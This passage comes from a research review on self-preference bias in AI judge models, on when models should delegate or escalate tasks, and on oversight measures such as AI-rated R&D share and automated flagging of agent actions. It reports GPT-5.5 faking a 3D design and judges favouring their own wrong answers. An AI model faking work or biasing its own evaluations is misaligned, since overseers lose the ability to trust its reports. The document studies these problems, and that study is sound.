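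The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found no difference in quality, but the judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers. The study gives exact figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Recognised its own answer, before → after | Rejected its own wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
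| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to reduced recognition, but Mistral improved most even though it had rarely recognised its own answers. Similarly, Llama 3.3 70B recognised its own programs in only 7% of comparisons with GPT-4o's. Rewriting those programs in a different style lowered this to 4%, yet Llama's accuracy as a judge when its own program was wrong rose from 39% to 50%.

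Predictability could explain these results equally well, because replacing a model's chosen word with a synonym usually makes the text less predictable to that model. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had not written the answers, as both explanations predict.

Next, the researchers disguised the answers more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both were in the judge's own style. The judges became better at recognising their own answers and favoured their own wrong answers more. If the bias came from judges recognising their own style or finding it more predictable, the paraphrasing should have reduced it further.

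Suppose the judge originally chose option B and its rival chose C, which is correct. After the paraphrase, both explanations are in the judge's style, but one still argues for B. Whatever led the judge to choose B the first time can lead it to choose B again. The judge can also identify its own answer by checking which one matches the option it would choose. With differences in style gone, this match is the main thing left to guide its choice. A paraphrase might also weaken the rival's argument, which would similarly favour the judge's own answer.

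Style still mattered in a further test, where the researchers paired the judge's original wrong option with the rival's explanation and the correct option with one the judge had written. The three stronger judges chose the correct option more often than before, while the weaker ones chose their original wrong option more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models favour their own writing more strongly. Stronger models may also write more convincing explanations, which would persuade any judge.

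### Repeating the original mistake

The shared-belief explanation is much the same as the repeated-mistake one. It also fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding that judges who got a question wrong often prefer a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer.

Models from the same developer may also share mistakes. Pombal and colleagues had models predict whether programs would pass tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own failed code as for failed code from unrelated models, and 12 times as likely for failed code from GPT-OSS-120B, which has the same developer. GPT-OSS-120B favoured GPT-5's failed code (9 times) more than its own (6 times), which self-recognition doesn't easily explain. Part of the effect arises because models that program well make subtler mistakes. But when the researchers compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's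 ratio for its own code was still between 7 and 15 in most groups.

Nine of the 20 models tested by Yang and colleagues favoured other models' answers over their own equally good ones. Predictability and shared belief don't explain this, because both should make a judge favour its own work. Recognition might explain it if later training has taught some models to be modest about work they recognise as their own, but nobody has shown this.

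### Hiding names and rewriting answers

Hiding names is easy, but most of the bias described in this section appeared even when names were hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unsigned answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

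The measured gap of 1.22 places slightly overstates the bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up also moves others down. If every judge moves its own answer up by b places, the other seven answers fall by b/7 places on average. The gap is then b + b/7, so b is about 1.07.

On a subset of 200 questions, telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by 0.094 places. But in the merchant-risk study by Wang and colleagues, hiding names cut about a quarter off the gaps between the scores models gave themselves and the scores their peers gave them. Hiding names still makes sense because it stops judges from rewarding a famous name, but it should not be the only safeguard.

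Rewriting also has a modest effect. After the synonym edits, three of the four judges in the table still preferred their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The edits can also lead a judge to reject its own answer when it is right. Across pairs where the judge's own answer was right and pairs where it was wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Mahbub and Feng edited only the judge's answer, so whoever runs the comparison must know which one that is. They did not test editing both.

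### Outside judges and panels

A judge from another model family can't favour itself or its relatives, but its scores can still be unfair. On a medical benchmark, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five models, after adjusting for how lenient the judge was overall. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100, but Gemma 3 27B was further from the majority vote, underrating GPT-5 by 7.5 points.

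An outside judge can also be hard to find when the comparison includes every major developer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends a judge from a different family for comparisons between vendors, but acknowledges that the judge in its own chatbot test is from the same family as one of the models compared. Another judge it tested changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a setting meant to minimise randomness, so a single outside verdict can also be unreliable.

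A panel of judges reduces the effect of each judge's bias. In Pombal's code test, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's work and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On a test of simple instructions, where there was less bias to begin with, no individual reduction was statistically significant. Some bias remains after a vote because judges make the same mistakes. They agreed more often than chance even on criteria that every model's answer had failed, where such agreement can only come from shared errors.

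Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their claim that accurate members do most to reduce a panel's bias. It averages the members' individual biases and never measures the panel's own bias, and that average was higher for panels with more accurate members.

The panels in that code test included the author of the work, so excluding the author should reduce the bias further. When the researchers removed GPT-5's relatives from the panel that served as the standard on the medical benchmark, GPT-5's measured ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.67, so the relatives' votes had been hiding part of the bias. On K-Bench, dropping only GPT-5.6 Sol's scores put Claude Opus 5 in first place.

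Excluding self-scores causes a problem if judges differ in strictness. Suppose three models give equally good answers, and A scores every answer 5 while B and C score every answer 7. If no model scores its own answer, A's answer averages 7 and the others average 6. A comes first only because its answer is the only one not marked by the strictest judge. Subtracting each judge's average score before combining the results fixes this.

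### Reference answers and changes to the task

Giving the judge a correct reference answer should help most when the bias comes from the judge repeating its own mistake. None of these studies tested the same judges with and without a reference answer, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Some bias can remain, since the models in Teja and colleagues' study slightly favoured their own work even with reference answers.

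Two of Pombal's three tests, in which a program could check every criterion, offer the closest evidence on how a reference answer might help. On simple instructions, such as writing without commas, only two of 12 judges clearly favoured themselves, with ratios of 1.08 and 1.30. On code, eight did. A judge can see a comma but has to work out what code will do, which gives it a chance to repeat a mistake it made when writing the code. A reference answer is therefore probably most useful when the judge can compare it directly with the answer it is grading, though no judge is needed if a program can check the answer.

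*Beyond the Surface* also uses trusted judgments, but subtracts them from the judge's scores to isolate the judge's bias. Such judgments are expensive, so this method is more practical for checking a judge on a sample than for correcting every score.

A judge's bias also depends on how it compares answers. Pombal and colleagues found much more bias when judges chose between two answers than when they assessed each one separately. Yang and colleagues had four judges pick the better answer on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and then choose the answer that won on most of them. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average, but most of the reduction came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%.

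Longer reasoning has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes increased bias slightly. In Pombal's test of simple instructions, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort above the default increased its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

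### Whether a capable model makes a good judge

One possible remedy is to choose the most capable model as the judge, and some evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues found that models better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across mathematics, exam questions and programming. Mahbub and Feng found that larger models were more accurate judges overall, although they were worse at rejecting their own mistakes.

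General ability is a less reliable guide to how well a model judges. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judged whether requests were safe, using labels from human annotators. On two sets of requests, scores on general and multilingual knowledge tests correlated with judging performance at 0.62 and 0.68 on average. Instruction-following scores did not correlate with it significantly. The researchers conclude that a model's capabilities do not indicate how well it will judge. That is a little too strong given the correlations for knowledge, but the study included only about ten general-purpose judges, so correlations of that size are barely distinguishable from chance.

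Some models were large exceptions. Tiny Aya had the best score on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst judge of Korean requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges of multilingual requests but the best on English requests containing new slang and recent events.

This study covers only safety, where judges may already have firm standards for what is acceptable. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", judges often kept applying their old one. On one set of requests, they applied the new rules with 57.5% accuracy. Renaming the categories "1" and "2" raised this to 68.1%. The gain was smaller in most other tests, and in one, accuracy fell sharply.

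Strong models can also fail at judging everyday answers. In Yang's study, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking picked the clearly better answer only 55% and 51% of the time, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B picked it 77% of the time. The models had to reply with a single letter, which may have put those trained to reason at length at a disadvantage. A developer choosing a judge would therefore do better to test the candidates on a sample of the actual task, in its actual format, and to include cases where the judge's own answer is wrong.

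## Deciding when to hand a task to a stronger model or a person

To decide whether to delegate a task, a model has to compare itself with another model or a person before either has started, whereas a judge model compares answers after both models have done the work.

### A rule for delegating

Suppose success is worth V, failure costs L, and delegating costs an extra c, such as a higher price, a delay or a person's time. The model's own chance of success is p, and the other party's is q. On average, the two options are worth:

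keeping the task = pV − (1 − p)L = p(V + L) − L

delegating it = q(V + L) − L − c

Subtracting the first from the second shows that delegating is better when

q − p > c / (V + L)

Suppose V = 10, L = 10 and c = 2, and the model has a 0.5 chance of success while the other model or person has a 0.7 chance. The gap of 0.2 exceeds 2/20 = 0.1, so the model should delegate. The table shows what happens when the model misjudges these chances.

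| The model's error | Own chance, as it believes | Other's chance, as it believes | Choice | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | Delegate | +2 |
| Overrates itself by 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Keep | 0 |
| Overrates both by 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Delegate | +2 |

A model that overrates only itself keeps the task and loses 2 units on average, but if it overrates both parties equally, the errors cancel out and it still chooses correctly. The choice therefore depends on overplacement, not overestimation, and in this example the model chooses wrongly once its overplacement exceeds 0.1. Underplacement can also cause losses. If both parties had a 0.5 chance, a model that put the other's at 0.7 would delegate and lose 2 units without improving the chance of success. When delegating is free, as in the Delegate Game, any lead justifies it.

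To decide whether to decline a task altogether, a model must judge its absolute chance of success, as in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues. If success earns V, failure loses L and declining earns nothing, a model should attempt a task only when its chance of success p > L / (V + L). Suppose success earns 10 units, failure loses 10 and delegating takes off 2, so the threshold is 0.5. If the model's chance is 0.3 and the delegate's is 0.5, keeping the task loses 4 units on average, delegating loses 2, and declining loses nothing. A model that overrates both chances by 0.25 still correctly prefers delegating to keeping the task, but it expects delegating to earn 3 units and so fails to decline.

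### Escalating to a person

Sometimes a person's decision is correct by definition, for example when the task is to predict what that person would choose. Then q is 1, and the model has to judge only itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied this case. If a correct decision costs nothing, an error costs L and asking a person costs c, a model should ask when

p < 1 − c / L

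If an error costs four times as much as a person's time, a model should act alone only when its chance of success is above 75%. A model that overestimates its chance by 10 points will act alone whenever its true chance is above 65%. At a true chance of 70%, acting alone costs on average 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times as much as asking a person.

The researchers tested eight models from four families on five kinds of decision, using large sets of human data. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, which of two films a user would prefer, and whom people would save in a driverless car accident. After each prediction, the model chose either to act on it or to escalate, leaving the decision to a person.

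To measure caution separately from confidence, the researchers told each model how accurate a simple rule had been on similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. Each threshold implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a person's time, equal to 1 / (1 − threshold). A threshold of 75%, for example, makes sense if an error costs four times as much as a person's time.

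| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None high enough |

The prompts did not specify how bad an error would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get a system that acted alone far more often. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. Values above 100% come from extending a fitted straight line and mean that the model tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high. The table leaves out the moral dilemmas, where the six models tested escalated at least 68% of the time.

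The researchers then removed the accuracy information to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the information, and the same share when told that its accuracy was 85%, they took that estimate to be 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Four models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 4 Maverick, were overconfident in at least three quarters of their combinations. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most of theirs.

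GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, so it looks well calibrated on average. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

These estimates are indirect. A model that isn't given an accuracy figure might escalate more often because it has less to go on, whatever it believes about its own accuracy. Also, if its escalation rate barely changes with the stated accuracy, a small difference in that rate produces a large difference in the estimate.

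Raising the threshold can correct steady overconfidence, but not errors like GPT-5-mini's, which change direction from task to task.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to improve the models' choices by telling them that an error counts four times as much against them as escalating, and by letting them reason for longer. The table gives the share of correct choices at that ratio.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
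|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved substantially only when it had both. The researchers then trained it to write out the calculation, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and escalating if the result was above 1. After that it made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which they had left out of the training. However, the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. When the prompt left it out, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. When errors cost four times as much as escalating, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own chances of being right.

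Models may also escalate less in real work than in tests of this kind. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) examines when agents should check with a user before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. All ten models asked the user less often when they had to carry out the task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. Rewording a question without changing its meaning shifted how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. The study concerns permission rather than ability, but in either case a threshold for escalating that was measured with one prompt may not hold for a working agent.

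### Training a model to judge its own chances

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six open models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. Each model first tried every training question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three right attempts, because guessing is more likely to succeed.

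The researchers compared two ways of teaching the model these labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate examples of the correct choice, with or without an explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasoning, made a choice, and received +1 if the choice matched the label and −1 if it did not.

The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the two choices, so a model cannot do well by always choosing to solve. These are the results for Qwen3-4B in mathematics:

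| Training | Macro-F1 | Problem-solving ability retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Imitating the labels alone | 0.41 | 13.3% |
| Imitating labels with its own explanations | 0.65 | 95.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% |

Reinforcement learning had the highest macro-F1 for all six models in mathematics. Its advantage was smaller in science, where Qwen3-14B did slightly better with supervised fine-tuning on explanations.

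Training a model to judge which questions it can solve can make it worse at solving them, because it uses the same network for both. This changes which questions it should attempt. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions and learns to label all 100 correctly. If the training leaves it able to solve only 20 of those 60, it will attempt 40 questions it can no longer solve, even though its decisions match the labels it learned. Blandfort and Pawar ran into a similar problem when training a model on its own record changed the behaviour that the record described.

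Yang and colleagues therefore tested each model again after training and scored its choices against its new abilities. After reinforcement learning, an average of 4.5% of questions had switched between solvable and unsolvable. Retesting an unchanged model should switch about 5.4% by chance, so training had hardly changed which questions the models could solve.

A model can also delegate about the right number of questions but the wrong ones. After imitating a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its choices to solve or delegate were correct, slightly below the 81.8% it would have got right by always choosing to solve. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were correct.

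Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned about their own abilities or only about difficulty in general. They compared two Qwen models with an unrelated model, OLMoE, on 722 programming problems. A Qwen model's choices correlated with its own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success rate. Its choices correlated with OLMoE's success rate at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for its own. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than Moran and Whiting found in models without such training. But OLMoE's success rate alone is a rough measure of shared difficulty, and a consensus of many models might have explained more of the choices.

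The training also improved results when a small model could delegate to Qwen3-235B, which answered 86% of the mathematics questions correctly. Qwen3-1.7B answered 60% correctly alone and 73% when it chose which questions to delegate. Delegating the same number at random gave 65%. Qwen3-4B scored 69% alone, 80% when it chose which questions to delegate, and 72% with random delegation.

The labels do not quite fit the delegation rule, because they ignore the stronger model's chances of success. A mathematics question that the small model solves once in five attempts counts as solvable, so the training rewards the model for keeping it. If the stronger model would solve it nine times in ten, delegating would be better unless it were very expensive. The training can also lead the small model to delegate a question that neither model can solve, which wastes money.

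### Choosing among peers

An agent that can delegate to several peers has to predict how likely each one is to succeed. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models from seven developers. The models worked as agents on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), τ-bench (customer service under company rules) and BFCL (using software functions over several turns). An agent could pass parts of a task to any of the other ten models, up to ten times per task.

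The researchers estimated what perfect delegation would achieve. They identified the main skill each task required and found the model with the best record on that skill in an earlier set of tasks. They assumed this model would do the whole task and succeed at its earlier rate.

| Benchmark | Actual score | Estimate for perfect delegation | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 27 |
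| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15 |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31 |

Much of this gap is the difference between an average model and the best one. On GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 could have risen from 17% to 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was already at 93% and had almost nothing to gain. A developer could get much of the benefit by giving the work to a stronger model from the start. The estimate may also be too high, because some of the success rates came from few tasks (11 in one case), and the highest rate may partly reflect luck. It also leaves out the cost of delegating. But an agent that knew which peer would succeed on each task could do better than the estimate.

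Gao and colleagues then varied what the agents knew about their peers. An agent choosing at random among the ten peers would pick the one with the best record on the relevant skill about 10% of the time.

| Information about peers | Delegations to the best peer |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Public claims and leaderboards, in the instructions | 7.5% |
| Statistics from earlier tasks, in the instructions | 20.8% |
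| Summaries by two judge models, in the instructions | 15.5% |
| Statistics from earlier tasks, only on request | 29.5% |

The agents did little better than chance when they had only names, and summaries of public claims seem to have made their choices worse. Recorded results helped, especially when the agents had to look them up.

Better choices had no statistically significant overall effect on scores, and average scores changed by at most 2.3 points on any benchmark. One reason is that the agents rarely delegated. With names only, they made 0.41 delegations per task on GAIA and 0.02 on τ-bench.

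The doubling from 14.2% to 29.5% also overstates the improvement, because the total number of delegations fell from 339 to 122. Delegations to the best peer fell from about 48 to 36, while those sent elsewhere fell from about 291 to 86. The statistics seem to have mainly reduced poor delegations, which may explain why costs fell slightly while quality stayed the same.

Some agents favoured peers from their own developer. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though this figure comes from only 52 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance. Favouring a developer's own models isn't necessarily a mistake, because one of them may be the best available.

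### Acting on what is known about a partner

Even when told how reliable a partner is, a model may make poor decisions about when to rely on it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The prompts stated how reliable the partners were and what each option cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios.

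Most models made unnecessary checks. A check is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 units and reduced the loss by 0.046, but six of the seven models still checked. Across 32 scenarios where it was best not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of the unnecessary checks could not have improved any later decision, whatever their result.

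The simple rule doesn't account for what delegating can reveal about a partner. In a route-planning scenario, using two advisers' routes at once had a slightly lower immediate cost than relying on one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but it revealed only whether at least one route had worked, not whose. Starting with one adviser reduced the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sol chose the option that was better in the long run every time, Sonnet once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never.

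For 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang calculated the exact probabilities from the rules and the evidence so far and gave them to the models. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of its eight but made five new ones, so each ended with only one fewer error. Both models sometimes chose badly even when they did not have to estimate anyone's reliability.

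### Self-routing and outside routers

A developer can let each model decide whether to answer a question or pass it on, which is called self-routing, or use an outside router, a separate program that chooses which model handles each request. Outside routers usually learn from records of which models answered which past questions correctly.

Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiSRouter*, built a self-routing system from five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A question starts with the smallest model, which answers it or passes it to the next. The largest has to answer whatever reaches it. In training, a model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and √(1 − α) for passing, where α is the importance of cost. Answering therefore pays only if

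p > √(1 − α)

This threshold is 89% when α is 0.2, 71% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 0.8. The reward for passing is the same for every question, so a model has to predict only its own success. With α at 0.5, the results were:

| System | Accuracy | Average cost | Accuracy minus half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model only | 85% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| GraphRouter, the best outside router tested | 77% | 0.46 | 0.53 |
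| DiSRouter | 77% | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Cheapest model that can solve each question | 93% | 0.29 | 0.79 |

DiSRouter matched GraphRouter's accuracy at about 30% lower cost, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to self-knowledge. In a test where guessing would score 50%, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether it could answer a question 80% of the time, compared with 71% for an outside classifier built on a different model of similar size. But the two were trained differently, and the self-routing model may just have become better at recognising questions that are hard for every model.

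In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) trained small models to follow each answer with a marker for "confident" or "unconfident", using the models' own right and wrong answers as examples. The system kept an answer if the probability of the "confident" marker was high enough, and otherwise sent the question to a larger model, Llama 3 70B. On the MMLU exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to send only 39% of questions to the larger model to match its accuracy, compared with at least 90% using the other confidence measures tested.

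That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the small model had extra training on the task and the large one did not. A version of the small model trained on a different set of questions had to hand about 70% of questions to the large one. The study also shows why calibration is not enough for routing, which depends on discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics questions, one confidence measure had about half the calibration error of another (0.027 against 0.055), but with it the small model had to hand over 90% of questions instead of 70%.

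Outside routers have a clear limit too. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 of them on five benchmarks. One of the simplest, which picks the model that did best on similar past questions, averaged 76.95% accuracy, compared with 77.01% for the best router. Even the best set-ups were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would pick a model with the right answer whenever one existed. Combining 13 times as much training data with a larger, specially trained text-reading component raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

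The routers had mostly learned which models were strong overall. They chose wrongly 5 to 12 times as often on questions that only a few models answered correctly as on easier ones. Results from *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, suggest the same limit. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that the best single model on that benchmark averaged 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and a perfect router 91.6%. Choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight would have scored 73.1%. Recorded results can therefore show which model is best at a kind of task, but they are much less useful for predicting which model will answer a particular question correctly.

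Neither approach has proved better in general. Zheng and colleagues did not test DiSRouter against the simple lookup method, and Lu and colleagues did not test models trained to judge themselves.

Self-routing probably works best when a cheap model can pass questions to one that is better at nearly everything. If the stronger model's chance of being right is always about 0.9 and delegating requires a lead of 0.1, the cheap model should delegate whenever its own chance, p, is below 0.8, so it needs to estimate only p. Self-routing also adapts easily when the available models change. DiSRouter still scored 0.60 after the researchers removed two of its five models without retraining the others. But a developer usually has to train each model to estimate its own chances, which may be impossible for a model available only through a company's API.

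An outside router is the better choice when models have different strengths and the system must choose among them. It also puts every model on the same scale, which stated confidence does not. However, the router needs results from similar tasks, which a newly released model may not have. If an attempt takes little compute and the result is easy to assess, it may be better to let the small model try first, as Chuang and colleagues did. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need evidence from a partial attempt to improve much further.

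A system can also combine an agent's stated confidence with its past success rate on the same kind of task. In *MetaCogAgent*, Wang and Shu (2026) weighted these at 60% and 40%. Their system answered 82.4% of questions correctly, compared with 78.1% without stated confidence and 79.2% when the success rates did not update. This is weak evidence, because all three agents were the same GPT-4 model with different instructions, and the researchers built the benchmark themselves.

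The weighting also makes the system vulnerable to overconfidence. The agents delegated when the combined figure fell below 50%, or below a slightly higher threshold if its two parts disagreed strongly. Under those rules, an agent that always claimed 90% confidence would keep any kind of task it had solved at least 24% of the time, even if another agent nearly always succeeded at it.

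## What oversight and deployment decisions can rest on

A poor choice about delegating usually leads to one failed task. But companies also use models' judgments in decisions with wider effects, such as how closely to supervise AI research or which job applicants to interview. In these cases, models judge either their own work or text that resembles it.

### Claude's rating of its own share of research

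Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed ways for outsiders to track how much AI is building its own successors. One is an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does, which put the share that Claude led at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Claude models produced the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude judge rated each on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI)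 to 5 (AI works entirely alone).

At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI and people collaborate. The judge rated 26% of the work at level 4, more than 90% at level 3 or above, and none at level 5. So at least 64% was at level 3, and a judge that slightly overrates AI's role could move some of it to level 4. If Claude led 20% of the work and collaborated on 70%, a judge that wrongly rated one in ten collaborative tasks as level 4 would report 27% at that level.

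Generous judging doesn't explain the rise since February as easily. If the same judge applied the same standard to both months, and people and Claude already collaborated on much of the work in February, generous judging would have inflated February's figure too.

Earlier evidence doesn't show which way a Claude judge would err. Models tend to describe themselves more flatteringly than they describe AI agents in general, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own unsigned answers. Using a separate Claude model as the judge doesn't remove mistakes that both models make.

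The most direct check would be to have the staff who did the work rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, Park (2026) writes that outside verification would require a common method and tests of the judge, either by a third party or with another company's model. Anthropic said in September that it planned to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

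METR, which evaluates AI systems, has since examined a related question with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning in full.

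The two results measure different things, but a rough calculation can connect them. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time. If Claude did that part instantly and nothing else got faster, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Doubling the pace would require speeding up the other 74% as well. That fits METR's finding that most of the speed-up comes from AI helping researchers, not from AI working alone.

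Decisions about safeguards often depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. An index with an unknown error can show a steep rise without settling that question, because it requires more precision than spotting a trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

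Anthropic also uses automated review to decide which of its agents' actions people look at. IT之家 reports that one system flags about 100,000 conversations a week and sends roughly the 50 with the highest priority to a person, or about one in 2,000. With so few reviews, putting the worst cases first matters much more than having calibrated risk estimates. Outsiders could test whether the system does this by measuring how often it catches known misbehaviour.

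### Counting finished tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, took a different approach. It estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
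| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Someone deciding what to delegate needs these separate rates, because an overall average would understate how well agents monitor training runs and overstate how well they write that code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

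OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% do not show which company has automated more of its research. An agent that does most of a job but needs one correction from its supervisor could count as leading in Anthropic's index and as failing in OpenAI's. OpenAI's success rate is more useful for deciding whether to delegate a job, since it estimates the agent's chance of finishing alone.

But success rates depend on which tasks people hand over. Suppose agents complete 60 of 100 easy tasks. Encouraged, researchers also give them 100 harder ones, and the agents complete 30. The success rate falls from 60% to 45%, although the agents are as able as before and finish more work. The time bands are also uncertain because they rely on estimates of human effort. If tasks that would take a person one hour end up in the two-to-four-hour band, agents will seem better at long tasks than they are.

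Somebody also has to check whether a task succeeded, because a model may not notice that it failed. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a case in which GPT-5.5 faked a 3D design. To catch the fake, a grader had to open the project and inspect its geometry, which a judge model won't do if it can't reliably operate the software. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, the automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

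### Choosing among job applicants

Employers use models to screen résumés that applicants may have written with the same models. Xu, Li and Jiang tested the effects of this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used and removed the opening summary from each. They then had models write new summaries from the rest of the résumé, at the usual length of the human ones.

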